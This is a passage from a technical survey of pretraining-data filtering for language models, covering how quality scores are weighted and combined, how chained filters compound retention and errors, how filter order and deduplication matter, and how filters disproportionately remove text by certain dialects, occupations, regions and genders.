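The textbook chapter comes first with raw scores, where the probability hardly affects the sum. Z-scores put the forum explanation first because its probability is far above the others. Ranks put the lecture notes first because they come second on both scores, and ranks don't reflect how far ahead the forum explanation is on probability. Exponential scaling keeps the textbook chapter first, as with raw scores, but moves the forum explanation from fourth to second.

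None of these orders is the correct one. Ranks make sense if the developer trusts a classifier's ordering of pages but not the size of the gaps between their scores. Z-scores make sense if the gaps are meaningful. However, Paruolo and colleagues warn that z-scores work less well when a distribution is very skewed, as classifier probabilities often are. Both methods depend on the pool, so an unchanged page's total can differ from one crawl to the next. A developer can prevent this by calculating the averages or percentiles once, on a fixed reference sample.

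Earlier vetoes also change how much effect a weight has. If a pipeline has already discarded the dirtiest pages, the remaining ones differ less in cleanliness, so the same written weight on it has less effect than it would on the raw crawl. It is therefore safer to check effective weights on the documents that reach the sum.

### Fitting weights to small models

A developer can train models on data selected with different weights and see which weights produce the best models, instead of choosing weights by hand. The four-score experiment by Zhuang and colleagues was a small version of their method, Meta-rater. The full version uses 25 scores: 11 surface features such as word count, three measures of similarity to books, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and 11 ratings from models.

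The researchers fitted the weights as described in the last section. They trained 256 small proxy models, each with 18 million parameters, on half a billion tokens apiece, and judged each set of weights by its proxy's loss (average prediction error) on a validation set. They averaged the sets of weights predicted to do best and used the result to select data for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as before.

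| Selection method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 43.78 |
| Equal-weight mean of 25 scores | 44.65 |
| Random, with twice the training tokens | 45.70 |
| Best single score (educational value) | 46.16 |
| Fitted weights on 25 scores | 47.01 |

Fitted weights clearly beat equal weights, but they beat the best single score by less than a point. With 128 proxy models instead of 256, their average was 45.9%, below the best single score. The proxies take under 1% of the computation needed to train the final model. Scoring the corpus takes the most, about 1.4 times as much as training the model, although other projects can reuse the scores.

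Of the 25 fitted weights, 22 fall between 3.7% and 5.6%, close to the 4% each would have under equal weighting. The other three are cleanliness (1.17%), average word length (0.65%) and writing style (0.05%). Much of the improvement over the plain mean may therefore come from nearly removing these three scores, but the experiments don't test this separately.

A fitted weight reflects what a score adds when the others are already in the sum, so a useful score can get almost no weight if others capture the same information. Zhuang and colleagues interpret the weights as measures of how much each score matters, but their results make that hard to accept. Selecting by writing style alone produced higher accuracy (45.83%) than selecting by reasoning alone (45.28%), even though writing style received almost no weight and reasoning received 4.44%. Cleanliness also beat professionalism when used alone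 but got less than a third of professionalism's weight.

A modest weight can also be misleading when scores overlap, because the list of weights doesn't show which scores are correlated. The three similarity scores have correlations above 0.95 with one another, and their fitted weights add up to 13.3%. If all the scores had the same variance, these three together would contribute about 11 times as much variance as one independent score with a weight of 4%.

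A score's spread can also vary by subject. An educational rating may separate science pages from celebrity news well but hardly distinguish one science page from another. Using it on a mixed pool would then mostly select pages by subject. QuaDMix, a 2025 method, addresses the balance between subjects. According to the survey by Xu and colleagues, it combines several quality scores with domain labels to balance quality against diversity.

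Zhuang and colleagues handled the same problem by fixing the share of text from each source, such as books, code and web pages. When they dropped the fixed shares and selected only from Common Crawl, average accuracy fell from 47.0% to 45.2%. Some of that loss probably comes from having no books or reference works to choose from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

### Adding three classifier scores

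*Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* measures quality more simply, by adding an educational score, the DCLM classifier's score and similarity to Wikipedia with equal weights. It first rescales the second and third scores to match the distribution of the educational score. This should give the three similar variances, so the equal weights come closer to equal influence than they would on raw scores. The rescaling doesn't remove any overlap between the scores.

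After reading samples, the researchers found that most pages with a total below 4 out of 15 were poor, and they removed these pages. This cut 40% to 50% of the pool. They then chose a set of documents to maximise

λ × quality + (1 − λ) × diversity

where quality is the average total score and diversity is higher when the documents' embeddings (lists of numbers representing their meaning) are less alike. Diversity belongs to the whole set, so the method can't simply rank pages and take the top ones. It gives each page a probability of selection, draws many trial sets, and raises the probabilities of pages that appear in the better sets.

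The final dataset used λ = 0.5, which gives quality and diversity equal nominal weight. As the formulas are written, however, quality can range from 0 to 15 and the diversity measure only from −0.5 to 0, so λ is a poor guide to which had more influence. This may be one reason the researchers recommend values between 0.1 and 0.5, which give diversity at least half the nominal weight.

The method selected 1.5 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The researchers trained a dense 1.5-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens and a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, on 300 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on 12 tasks.

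| Training data | 1.5B dense model (%) | 7B mixture-of-experts model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, unselected | 44.9 | 50.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| FineWeb selected by DCLM score | 46.9 | 52.2 |
| Three scores plus diversity | 48.1 | 52.6 |

The combined method also beat the best of the other baselines by 0.9 points on the smaller model and 0.4 on the larger one. Using the three quality scores without the diversity term did better than FineWeb-Edu but worse than the full method. The study did not compare equal weights with others, so its results support combining the three scores but don't show that a third each is the right mix.

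### Adding or multiplying centrality and quality

*Hubs or Fringes* tests whether to add or multiply two scores for each page, the page's DCLM classifier rating and its site's centrality in the network of web links. Betweenness, the more successful of the two centrality measures studied, counts how often a site lies on the shortest path of links between two other sites.

The researchers trained models with about 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over 23 tasks. Their best mixes combined high-quality central pages with high-quality peripheral ones. To find the peripheral ones, they subtracted quality from centrality or divided centrality by quality, and kept the pages with the lowest results.

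| Selection method | 400M model (%) | 1.4B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.5 | 39.8 |
| Quality score only | 34.5 | 42.3 |
| Best result from adding and subtracting | 35.1 | 43.7 |
| Best result from multiplying and dividing | 34.5 | 43.8 |

Multiplying scored 0.1 points higher than adding on the larger model, which is too little to mean anything. Changing the share of central pages had a larger effect, as results from multiplying betweenness and quality ranged from 42.8% to 43.8%. Adding and multiplying both averaged 43.3% across all the betweenness mixes in the study.

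The experiment also, in effect, compares two ways of scaling a sum rather than a sum with a product. As the first section explained, multiplying the rescaled scores ranks pages in the same order as adding the raw ones.

The scaling may have left centrality with very little effective weight. Facebook has the highest betweenness score, 0.198, while Wikipedia has 0.025 and most sites fall between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵. The exponential formula turns these scores into 1 for Facebook, 0.84 for Wikipedia and 0.82 for almost every other site. The same formula would map quality probabilities between 0 and 1 to values between 0.37 and 1. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, quality alone would decide the order of nearly all pages outside a few giant sites.

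On the larger model, all 18 combinations of centrality and quality beat the quality score alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. On the smaller model, only one of eight did. All 18 comparisons on the larger model use the same quality-only model, so if that model scored low by chance, this could account for a good part of the advantage. About two-thirds of the largest gain, 1.5 points, comes from two of the 23 tasks. On these, the quality-only model was barely better than guessing, with 50.8% on yes-or-no questions and 21.9% on questions with five options.

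### What fitted weights optimise

Fitted weights are the best ones for whatever measure the researchers used to fit them. Meta-rater minimises loss on a validation set, so a different validation set could produce different weights. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee better answers. In an earlier study cited by Xu and colleagues, selecting text for its writing style gave the lowest perplexity, a measure based on loss, but benchmark scores were little better than with random selection.

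Fitting directly to benchmarks can lower scores on other benchmarks. *Hubs or Fringes* includes WebOrganizer as a baseline, which sorts pages by topic and format and trains 512 small models to tune the proportions for two benchmarks, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). Combined with the DCLM quality filter, it scored 61.2% on HellaSwag, against 57.3% for the filter alone. But on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 52.2% against 60.3%. On MMLU it scored about as well as guessing, as did every other 1.4-billion-parameter model in the comparison. WebOrganizer fits proportions of topics instead of weights on scores, but weights fitted to a benchmark carry the same risk.

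The size of the model used to fit the weights may also matter. Zhuang and colleagues repeated their fitting with proxies of 46 million parameters instead of 18 million, and the two sets of weights selected 94.6% of the same data. This suggests that small changes in proxy size matter little, but both proxies are tiny compared with the models developers want to train. Zhuang and colleagues also trained models with 3.3 billion and 7.2 billion parameters on data selected with the fitted weights, and these beat models trained on randomly selected data by 1.7 and 3.1 points. They did not compare the fitted weights with equal weights or the best single score at those sizes, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the fitting.

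In a more worrying example, *Hubs or Fringes* tested six mixes of central and peripheral pages, without using quality scores. On the 400-million-parameter model, the best mix had 25% central pages by the study's second centrality measure, and the worst had 50% by betweenness. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, these two swapped places, so a developer who had used the small model to choose the mix would have picked the worst one for the larger model. That mix did slightly worse than random selection. The six mixes differed by only about one point on the small model, so its ranking may have been mostly noise.

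## How much text does a chain of filters remove?

A developer who ranks documents by a weighted sum can keep exactly 10% of them by choosing the right cutoff. A pass-all cascade doesn't give this control because each rule has its own threshold, and the share of text that survives depends on how often the rules reject the same documents.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose one filter keeps a share r₁ of the pool when it runs alone, and another keeps r₂. These are their separate rates. In a cascade, the second filter receives only what passed the first, so what matters is its conditional rate, the share of those survivors that it keeps. For n filters:

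retention = r₁ × r(2 | 1) × r(3 | 1, 2) × … × r(n | 1, …, n − 1)

Here r(3 | 1, 2) is the share that filter 3 keeps of the text that passed filters 1 and 2. This formula always holds. If the filters are independent, passing one doesn't change the chance of passing another, so the conditional rates equal the separate rates and retention is r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ. Ten independent filters that each keep 90% of the text leave about 35% of it.

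Without independence, the separate rates only set limits on the answer:

max(0, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ retention ≤ the smallest of r₁, …, rₙ

Retention reaches the upper limit when the strictest filter rejects everything that the others would. It reaches the lower limit when the filters reject as little of the same text as possible, so that their losses add up. For the ten filters that each keep 90%, the limits are 0% and 90%, so the filters' separate rates can be of little use for estimating the total.

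Conditional rates, which measure the share each filter removes of the text that reaches it, are more useful. FineWeb had about 36 trillion tokens after its basic filters and 20 trillion after deduplication. Penedo and colleagues then applied most of C4's filters, which removed about 7% of tokens in their tests, and three filters of their own, which removed about 22%. Multiplying 20 trillion by 0.93 and 0.78 gives 14.5 trillion. This is close to the published total of 15 trillion, although the two percentages come from a single crawl and the total covers 96 crawls.

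The shares of text that successive filters keep can be multiplied only if they use the same unit and each is measured on what the previous filter left. In Dolma, removing repeated web addresses cut 53.2% of documents, and removing identical documents cut 14.9% of the rest, so 0.468 × 0.851, or 39.8%, remained. The third step removed 18.7% of paragraphs, not documents, so that rate can't be included in the multiplication. The choice of unit can also change which filter looks stricter. In *FLUX*, the minimum-length rule removed 9 million documents and the maximum-length rule only 5,969, but the maximum-length rule removed almost four times as many tokens.

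*From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for phones, lists the yield of each filtering step as a share of both the original documents and those left by the previous step. Reporting both is good practice because late steps seem to remove little when measured only against the original pool.

### Three filters on Common Crawl

Mohri and colleagues ran an English filter, a repetition filter and a stop-word filter separately on a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The repetition filter rejects documents in which too many lines, paragraphs or word sequences are duplicates. The stop-word filter requires at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight common English words, such as "the", "of" and "with". They also ran the full heuristic stage of the DCLM pipeline, which contains these three filters and similar ones, and then the complete pipeline.

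| Filter or stage | Share of original tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English filter alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition filter alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word filter alone | 50.4% |
| All three, if they were independent | 6.4% |
| Full heuristic stage | 13% |
| Full pipeline, with deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The three filters together keep between 13% and 28.2%. The lower bound is what the whole heuristic stage keeps, since the stage includes these filters and can only remove more. The upper bound is what the strictest filter keeps on its own. The three therefore keep at least twice what independence predicts, so they must remove much of the same text. Of the tokens that pass the English filter, 46% also pass everything else in the stage. If the repetition and stop-word filters were independent of the English filter and of each other, those two alone would leave only 23% of the English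 text.

These figures don't show which filters overlap. Multiplying the shares of tokens kept by the two filters in each pair gives 12.8%, 14.2% and 22.8%, so, allowing for rounding, any one pair could be independent. The English and stop-word filters seem the most likely to overlap, since a page in Japanese will usually fail both, but they can't be close to duplicates. The stop-word filter keeps 50.4% of tokens and the English filter 28.2%, so at least 22% of all tokens pass the stop-word filter and fail the English one. Some of these may come from long foreign-language pages with an English menu, where two common words are easy to find, but Mohri and colleagues don't give the counts needed to check.

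A filter can remove a very different share of text when it runs after other filters than when it runs alone. The stop-word filter removed half the tokens when Mohri and colleagues ran it on a raw crawl, while a similar rule removed 0.03% in *FLUX*. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the pools and pipelines differ, but an earlier language filter would produce a gap like this.

Deduplication and the quality classifier then reduce the 13% of the original crawl left by the heuristic stage to 2.1%. They remove 11% of the original crawl, compared with 87% for the heuristics. But together they keep only 16% of the text that reaches them, so they are nearly as strict as the heuristic stage, which keeps 13%.

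### Filters that reject different text

Soldaini and colleagues found much less overlap between the filters for Dolma. They sorted their web pages into three groups by similarity to Wikipedia and sampled 24 million, 20 million and 43 million documents from the groups. They then calculated the correlations between five filters: the Gopher heuristic rules, deduplication, personal information, hate speech, and overlap with test data. The correlations were generally low. Pages with personal information were somewhat more likely to contain hate speech, probably because people often direct it at individuals. The Gopher rules and deduplication were negatively correlated because the rules reject many pages of random characters, which rarely have duplicates.

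The effect of correlation on retention is easy to calculate for two filters. If ρ is the correlation between passing one and passing the other, then

retention = r₁r₂ + ρ√(r₁(1 − r₁)r₂(1 − r₂))

If two filters each keep 70% of the text, together they keep 49% plus 21 points times ρ, the correlation between their decisions. A correlation of 0.1 raises retention to 51%, and complete overlap (ρ = 1) raises it to 70%. When correlation is low, each filter removes text that the others would keep, which is a good reason to have it, but total retention falls close to the product of the separate rates.

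Dolma tested two thresholds for removing toxic text. The strict one removed 29% to 35% of the text and the loose one 5.5% to 7.3%. Models trained on the strictly filtered data generally did better, but Dolma used the loose threshold because the strict one, combined with the other filters, would have left too few tokens.

The separate removal rates roughly explain this. Dolma's two sets of quality heuristics flagged 15.2% and 22.7% of characters, so if they were independent, they would together leave 65.5% of the text. An independent toxicity filter that removes 30% would reduce this to 46%, while one that removes 6% would reduce it to 62%. If the stricter toxicity filter had rejected only text that the heuristics already rejected, it would have removed nothing more.

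But a low correlation doesn't always mean that a filter adds anything. Suppose one filter rejects 30% of documents and another rejects 1%, all of which the first also rejects. The second filter is redundant, but the correlation is only 0.15 because the two rates are so different. For a filter that targets a rare problem, such as personal information, it is better to count the documents that only that filter rejects.

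FineWeb's three custom filters fall between the two cases. They reject pages with too few punctuated lines, too much duplicated text or too many short lines, and applied separately they remove 10.1%, 12.5% and 3.7% of tokens, respectively. Together they removed about 22%, compared with 24.3% if they were independent and 26.3% if they never rejected the same page. The filters therefore overlap somewhat, but their combined loss is still most of the sum of their separate losses.

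The results from Dolma and Common Crawl are consistent. Dolma compared filters for different kinds of problem, on pages that had already passed an English filter. Mohri and colleagues started from a crawl in every language, and mixing languages can by itself create overlap between filters. Suppose 30% of a pool is English. Filter A keeps 90% of the English pages and 20% of the others, filter B keeps 80% and 30%, and the two are independent within each language group. Across the whole pool, A keeps 41% of pages and B keeps 45%. If they were independent there too, 18% of pages would pass both, but 26% do. A developer who removed the other languages first would find no correlation. Mixed languages may explain part of the overlap on Common Crawl, though nobody has tested this.

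### When the order of the filters matters

A fixed test on an unchanged document gives the same result wherever it comes in the chain. If every filter works this way, the chain keeps the documents that pass all of them, whatever the order. Mathematicians say such filters commute. A developer can therefore choose the order that takes the least compute.

That order depends on how much compute each test uses and how strict it is. Suppose two tests use c₁ and c₂ units of compute per document and keep shares r₁ and r₂ of the documents. Running test 1 first uses c₁ + r₁c₂ per document, and running test 2 first uses c₂ + r₂c₁. Test 1 should go first if it uses less compute per document rejected, that is, if c₁/(1 − r₁) is smaller than c₂/(1 − r₂). *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) puts fast heuristics first for similar reasons.

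The order of the filters changes how many documents each one appears to remove, even when it doesn't change which documents are kept. If two filters each reject 30% of a pool and 20% of the pool fails both, whichever runs first removes 30% of the original pool and the other removes 10%.

Xu and colleagues group rule-based filters by whether they need a page's address, its text, or a comparison with other documents. What a filter in the last group removes usually depends on when it runs, because earlier steps change what it compares a document with. Three kinds of step cause most of this order dependence.

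We can apply two percentile cutoffs to the six documents from the earlier example. One keeps the top half by accuracy, and the other keeps the top two-thirds by clarity. The last three columns show which documents survive.

| Document | Accuracy | Clarity | Accuracy rule first | Clarity rule first | Both cutoffs set on the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | 8 | 8 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
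| School newspaper | 5 | 9 | | | |
| Bland summary | 6 | 6 | | Kept | |
| Repair forum thread | 9 | 3 | Kept | | |
| Advertisement | 2 | 10 | | | |
| Lab notes | 10 | 1 | | | |

If the accuracy rule runs first, the lab notes, the forum thread and the encyclopedia entry pass it, and the thread then only has to score higher than the lab notes to pass the clarity rule. If the clarity rule runs first, it removes the thread, and the summary then passes the accuracy rule because it only has to score higher than the newspaper and the advertisement. Calculating both cutoffs on the full pool makes the order irrelevant, but only one document survives instead of two.

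Some thresholds depend on the pool less obviously. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) sets each language's minimum language-identification score one standard deviation below the median, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. If an earlier step had removed the doubtful pages, the median would have been higher and the spread smaller, so the same formula would have given a stricter threshold.

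**Deduplication.** Suppose a crawl contains four copies of an article, and three fail a quality filter because they include too many menus and adverts. If the filter runs first, the clean copy survives. If deduplication runs first and keeps a copy at random, there is a 75% chance that it keeps one the filter will reject, and the article is lost.

There are still reasons to deduplicate early. Dolma's pipeline does it so that later steps have fewer documents to process. FineWeb2 did it to test many filters and see the final dataset each time, without deduplication changing the results afterwards.

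Which copy deduplication keeps can also matter. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) compared three policies, using models with 2 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Average accuracy was 60.5% when deduplication favoured older sources, 60.0% when the choice was random and 58.9% when it favoured recent sources. The gap of about 1.5 points between the best and worst policies is almost as large as the 1.75-point gain from deduplication in the same study. *Olmo 3* keeps the most recent copy, the worst policy in this experiment, but one comparison on small models doesn't show that this was a mistake for *Olmo 3*.

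FineWeb's developers found a more serious problem when they deduplicated across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest and working back. In the oldest crawls, this removed up to 90% of the text, because most good pages had a copy in a later crawl. The pages left in a 2013 crawl were mostly ones that nobody had copied and that hadn't reappeared, and they contained more adverts and lists of keywords. A model trained on the remaining 31 billion tokens did worse than one trained on text that had been removed. The developers then deduplicated each crawl separately, which kept 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and produced better models.

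**Edits within a document.** Many pipelines delete individual lines, such as cookie notices, which changes the text that later rules test. Suppose a rule requires at least 50 words and a page has 60, of which 15 are a cookie notice. The page fails if the notice is deleted before the length rule runs, but if the rule runs first, the page passes and is then cut to 45 words. An edit can also help a page pass. Deleting the signature repeated under every message in the boiler thread, for example, could let the thread pass a repetition filter.

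Albalak and colleagues describe a 2023 pipeline that discards a whole document if the deleted lines make up more than 5% of it. Dolma's developers ran paragraph removal last because they worried that missing paragraphs would disrupt the content filters.

### How small errors add up

Every filter rejects some documents the developer would want to keep. In a pass-all cascade, a good document survives only if none of the filters wrongly rejects it. If each of n rules wrongly rejects a share e of good documents, and the mistakes are independent, then a share (1 − e)ⁿ of the good documents survives.

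*The Nordic Pile* (Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus of mainly Nordic languages built with 16 quality filters, although not every filter applies to every type of text. The table shows what would happen to good documents in a chain of 16 filters. The error rates are invented because developers rarely measure them. In the last column, a document may fail one filter and still be kept.

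| Good documents each rule wrongly rejects | Lost if they must pass all 16 | Lost if they may fail one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 1% |
| 2% | 28% | 4% |
| 5% | 56% | 19% |

The chain of 16 filters removes more than a quarter of the good text, even though each filter keeps 98% of the good documents it checks. A developer who checks the filters one at a time would probably approve all of them, because 98% seems safe for a single rule.

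Allowing one failure adds a second term to the formula, so the share of good documents that survive is

(1 − e)ⁿ + ne(1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹

This recovers most of the loss when errors are rare, but it lets in more bad documents. Suppose each rule catches 30% of bad documents, again independently. A cascade of 16 rules lets through 0.3% of them, and the relaxed version lets through 2.6%, about eight times as many. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much of the pool is good. With an error rate of 2% and equal numbers of good and bad documents, the share of bad documents in the kept set rises from 0.5% to 2.6%. If only a tenth of the pool is good, it rises from 4% to 20%. A relaxed rule therefore works better late in a pipeline, after earlier steps have removed most of the bad documents.

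Allowing a page to fail one rule also works only when the rules detect similar, minor defects. With the three filters that Mohri and colleagues tested, it would admit any French page that was not repetitive and contained two English stop words. Rules for language and for serious defects, such as exposed medical records, have to remain hard vetoes, but a developer could allow one failure among the heuristics for line length, punctuation and symbols.

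Mistakes in real pipelines are unlikely to be independent. With 16 rules that each wrongly reject 2% of good documents, the total loss could be as low as 2% if they all reject the same documents, or as high as 32% if no two rules reject the same one. Overlap reduces the total loss but concentrates it on particular kinds of document, and allowing each document one failure saves few of those. A recipe made up of short lines without full stops, for example, can fail two of FineWeb's three custom filters for essentially the same reason. A developer could count failures of related rules as one.

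The Nordic Pile's pipeline records in each document's metadata every filter the document fails, which makes this kind of change easier to test. A developer can count the documents that failed exactly one rule and read a sample of them before deciding whether to let them back in.

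## Whose writing do chained filters exclude?

Suppose a pipeline runs six independent filters. Pages by one group of writers pass each filter 90% of the time, and pages by another group pass 80% of the time. After six filters, 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the first group's pages remain, but only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the second group's. If the second group wrote 10% of the original pool, it wrote about 5% of the kept set. A developer who checked the filters one at a time might accept each ten-point gap without noticing that together they halve the second group's share.

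A chain of filters multiplies the ratios between the two groups' pass rates. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, for each filter, so six filters give a ratio of 1.125⁶, or about 2. Gaps in percentage points can therefore be misleading. A lenient filter that keeps 94% of one group's pages and 90% of another's has a ratio of 1.04, while a strict one that keeps 14% and 10% has the same four-point gap but a ratio of 1.4.

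Overlap between filters limits this effect. If all six filters reject the same pages, 90% of the first group's pages and 80% of the second's survive. Gaps can also cancel out. If three filters favour the first group and three favour the second by the same amount, 37% of each group's pages survive. A pipeline's effect on a group depends on the size and direction of the gap at every step, but most researchers have tested filters one at a time.

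### Word lists and dialect

C4's rule against pages with obscene words shows how large the gap from a single filter can be. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without the rule. The rule removed 30 million of 395 million documents (about 8%), which contained 21% of the tokens. They estimated each document's dialect with a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, matched by location to US census data.

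| Most likely dialect | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

Documents in White-aligned English were 1.6 times as likely as those in African American English to survive this one rule.

Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the documents the list removed into clusters. Only 31% were in largely sexual clusters, and other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they tested, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed pages. In a sample they read, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

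The dialect figures are less certain than they look. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American Language (their term for the dialect) to read C4 documents that the same model had labelled. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of documents to which the model gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The 42% in the table therefore describes text that the model associates with African Americans, not necessarily text they wrote.

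Deas and colleagues then ran 16 newer filters on Common Crawl text, including language identifiers, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. Thirteen gave lower average scores to African American Language than to White Mainstream English. The African American Language texts were about a third shorter on average, which may explain some of the difference. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers with Wikipedia among their examples of good text, a result that critics of Wikipedia as a standard would not expect.

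*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns, partly because it tested some of the same filters. It ran two word lists and two toxicity classifiers over English sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, the C4 list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61% and 47%. These rates are high because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show how often the list would flag such mentions in a whole crawl. The other word list, which consists mainly of racist and misogynist terms, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

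### Place, occupation and subject

Quality classifiers can disadvantage people without reacting to any particular word. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI described for its 2020 model GPT-3. They trained it to distinguish books, Wikipedia articles and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, and matched the schools to official data about their areas.

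A regression on 968 of the schools estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant. The average score, which is the probability that an article is high quality, rose by one percentage point with any of these:

- a 14-point increase in the share of the county's population that is urban
- a 17-point increase in the share of local adults with a degree
- a doubling of local home values

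Each effect is small, but they add up. A school in an entirely urban county would score about 11 points higher than one in an entirely rural county if the urban county also had 40 percentage points more graduates and homes worth four times as much. The regression's factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

Subject matter had a larger effect. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. The classifier gave similar scores to news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and those they rated unreliable, so it is hard to defend the lower scores of rural schools as a side effect of selecting accurate text.

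Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied a much wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used those pages to identify each site's subject, its location and, for individuals, the creator's occupation. They ran ten filters on another page from each site: five quality models, the Gopher heuristics and four language identifiers. For most of the models, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages.

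Results differed widely by occupation. The Gopher heuristics removed 16% of counsellors' pages and 42% of jewellery designers'. The rebuilt GPT-3 classifier put 33% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom 10%. Less prestigious occupations tended to score lower on the quality models, though the relationship was weak. The Gopher heuristics removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors.

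Much of this difference probably comes from the kind of page each group publishes. Shops and designers often post pictures with short product descriptions, and a text filter evaluates only the descriptions. In a regression that included region, subject and page length, many subjects had a stronger effect than region, especially for the quality classifiers.

Region mattered more for the language filters. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages mix English with another language, and others contain local names that the software mistakes for foreign text. Asian pages still scored lowest on all four language filters after the researchers controlled for subject and length. The true gap may be larger, because the study included only pages that one of these filters had rated more than 50% likely to be English.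 A country's GDP was not significantly related to its pages' scores.

There is much less evidence about corpora in other languages. The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues leaves non-English text to future work. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) compares Romanian and English web text before and after filtering and finds differences in the topics that remain. It doesn't test whether filtering affects some Romanian speakers more than others.

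### Estimating the effect of a chain

Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately and point out that real pipelines combine them. The table below uses their figures to give a rough estimate for a hypothetical pipeline with the Gopher heuristics, an English filter (fastText) and a quality classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites. The overall rate for the heuristics is an average of the rates for individuals and organisations, weighted by the number of each.

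| Filter | Jewellery designers' pages removed | All pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher heuristics | 42% | 28% |
| English filter, lowest 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Quality classifier, lowest 10% | 21% | 10% |
| All three, if independent | 61% | 41% |

With the heuristics alone, an average page is 1.25 times as likely to survive as a jewellery designer's page. With all three filters, the ratio rises to 1.5. The real ratio may be lower, since a short product page could easily fail several of them at once.

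Compared with other subjects, personal blogs had a low removal rate under one filter and a high rate under the other, and the two differences roughly cancel. The Gopher heuristics removed only 19% of pages from sites in the blog category, among the lowest rates for any subject. The classifier based on Wikipedia's citations removed 21%, the highest rate for any subject. If the two filters removed pages independently, together they would keep 64% of blog pages and 65% of all pages, so an audit of either filter alone would have given the wrong impression of their combined effect.

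*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters and shows the same problem with gender. It used five samples of about 100,000 English web documents each and identified the well-known people mentioned in them. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality classifier trained on pages popular on Reddit removed 33.1% of the women's mentions and 44.6% of the men's. If the two filters are independent, 64% of the women's mentions and 54% of the men's survive both. Most of the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed more mentions of women, so someone who audited only those would wrongly conclude that women's mentions are also less likely to survive overall. These figures describe who appears in the text, which may be quite different from who wrote it.

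Comparing finished corpora avoids the assumption of independence but introduces other differences. Using the same dialect model as before, Deas and colleagues labelled 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, as African American Language, compared with 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. RedPajama-v2 and FineWeb differ in many ways besides their filters. But the educational classifier is the only step between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, so it probably caused most of the roughly thirtyfold drop. Some of that drop must come from lists of rappers' names and similar junk, which an educational classifier ought to remove.

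The pool may also be unbalanced before any filtering starts. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined this in DataComp, a benchmark for choosing pairs of images and captions. They ran its standard filter on 12.8 million pairs, keeping the 30% whose captions best matched their images as scored by OpenAI's CLIP model. Captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities passed less often than those with other identity terms. English captions passed 48% of the time, and captions in languages already rare in the pool tended to pass less often.

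For gender, Hong and colleagues used face-recognition software on about 11,000 images that each showed one face. Before filtering, 42% more images were labelled male than female. The pass rate for male images was only 3.8 percentage points higher, but this raised the surplus to 64%, an effect they call "exclusion amplification". Because the filter keeps only about a quarter of the images, a gap of 3.8 points is large in relative terms.

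The results are mixed. Images labelled as girls and young women passed the filter more often than those labelled as boys and young men, and images that a second method grouped with Black faces had the highest pass rate of any racial group. Both methods guess identity from appearance and can be wrong. The filter matches pictures with captions, so the results don't show what a text pipeline would do.

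### Effects on trained models

Dodge and colleagues write that models trained on filtered data will perform poorly on text by and about the excluded groups. This is plausible, but they didn't train a model to test it. A model might learn enough about a dialect from the examples that remain, or it might do badly even when trained on an unfiltered corpus because the dialect is so rare there.

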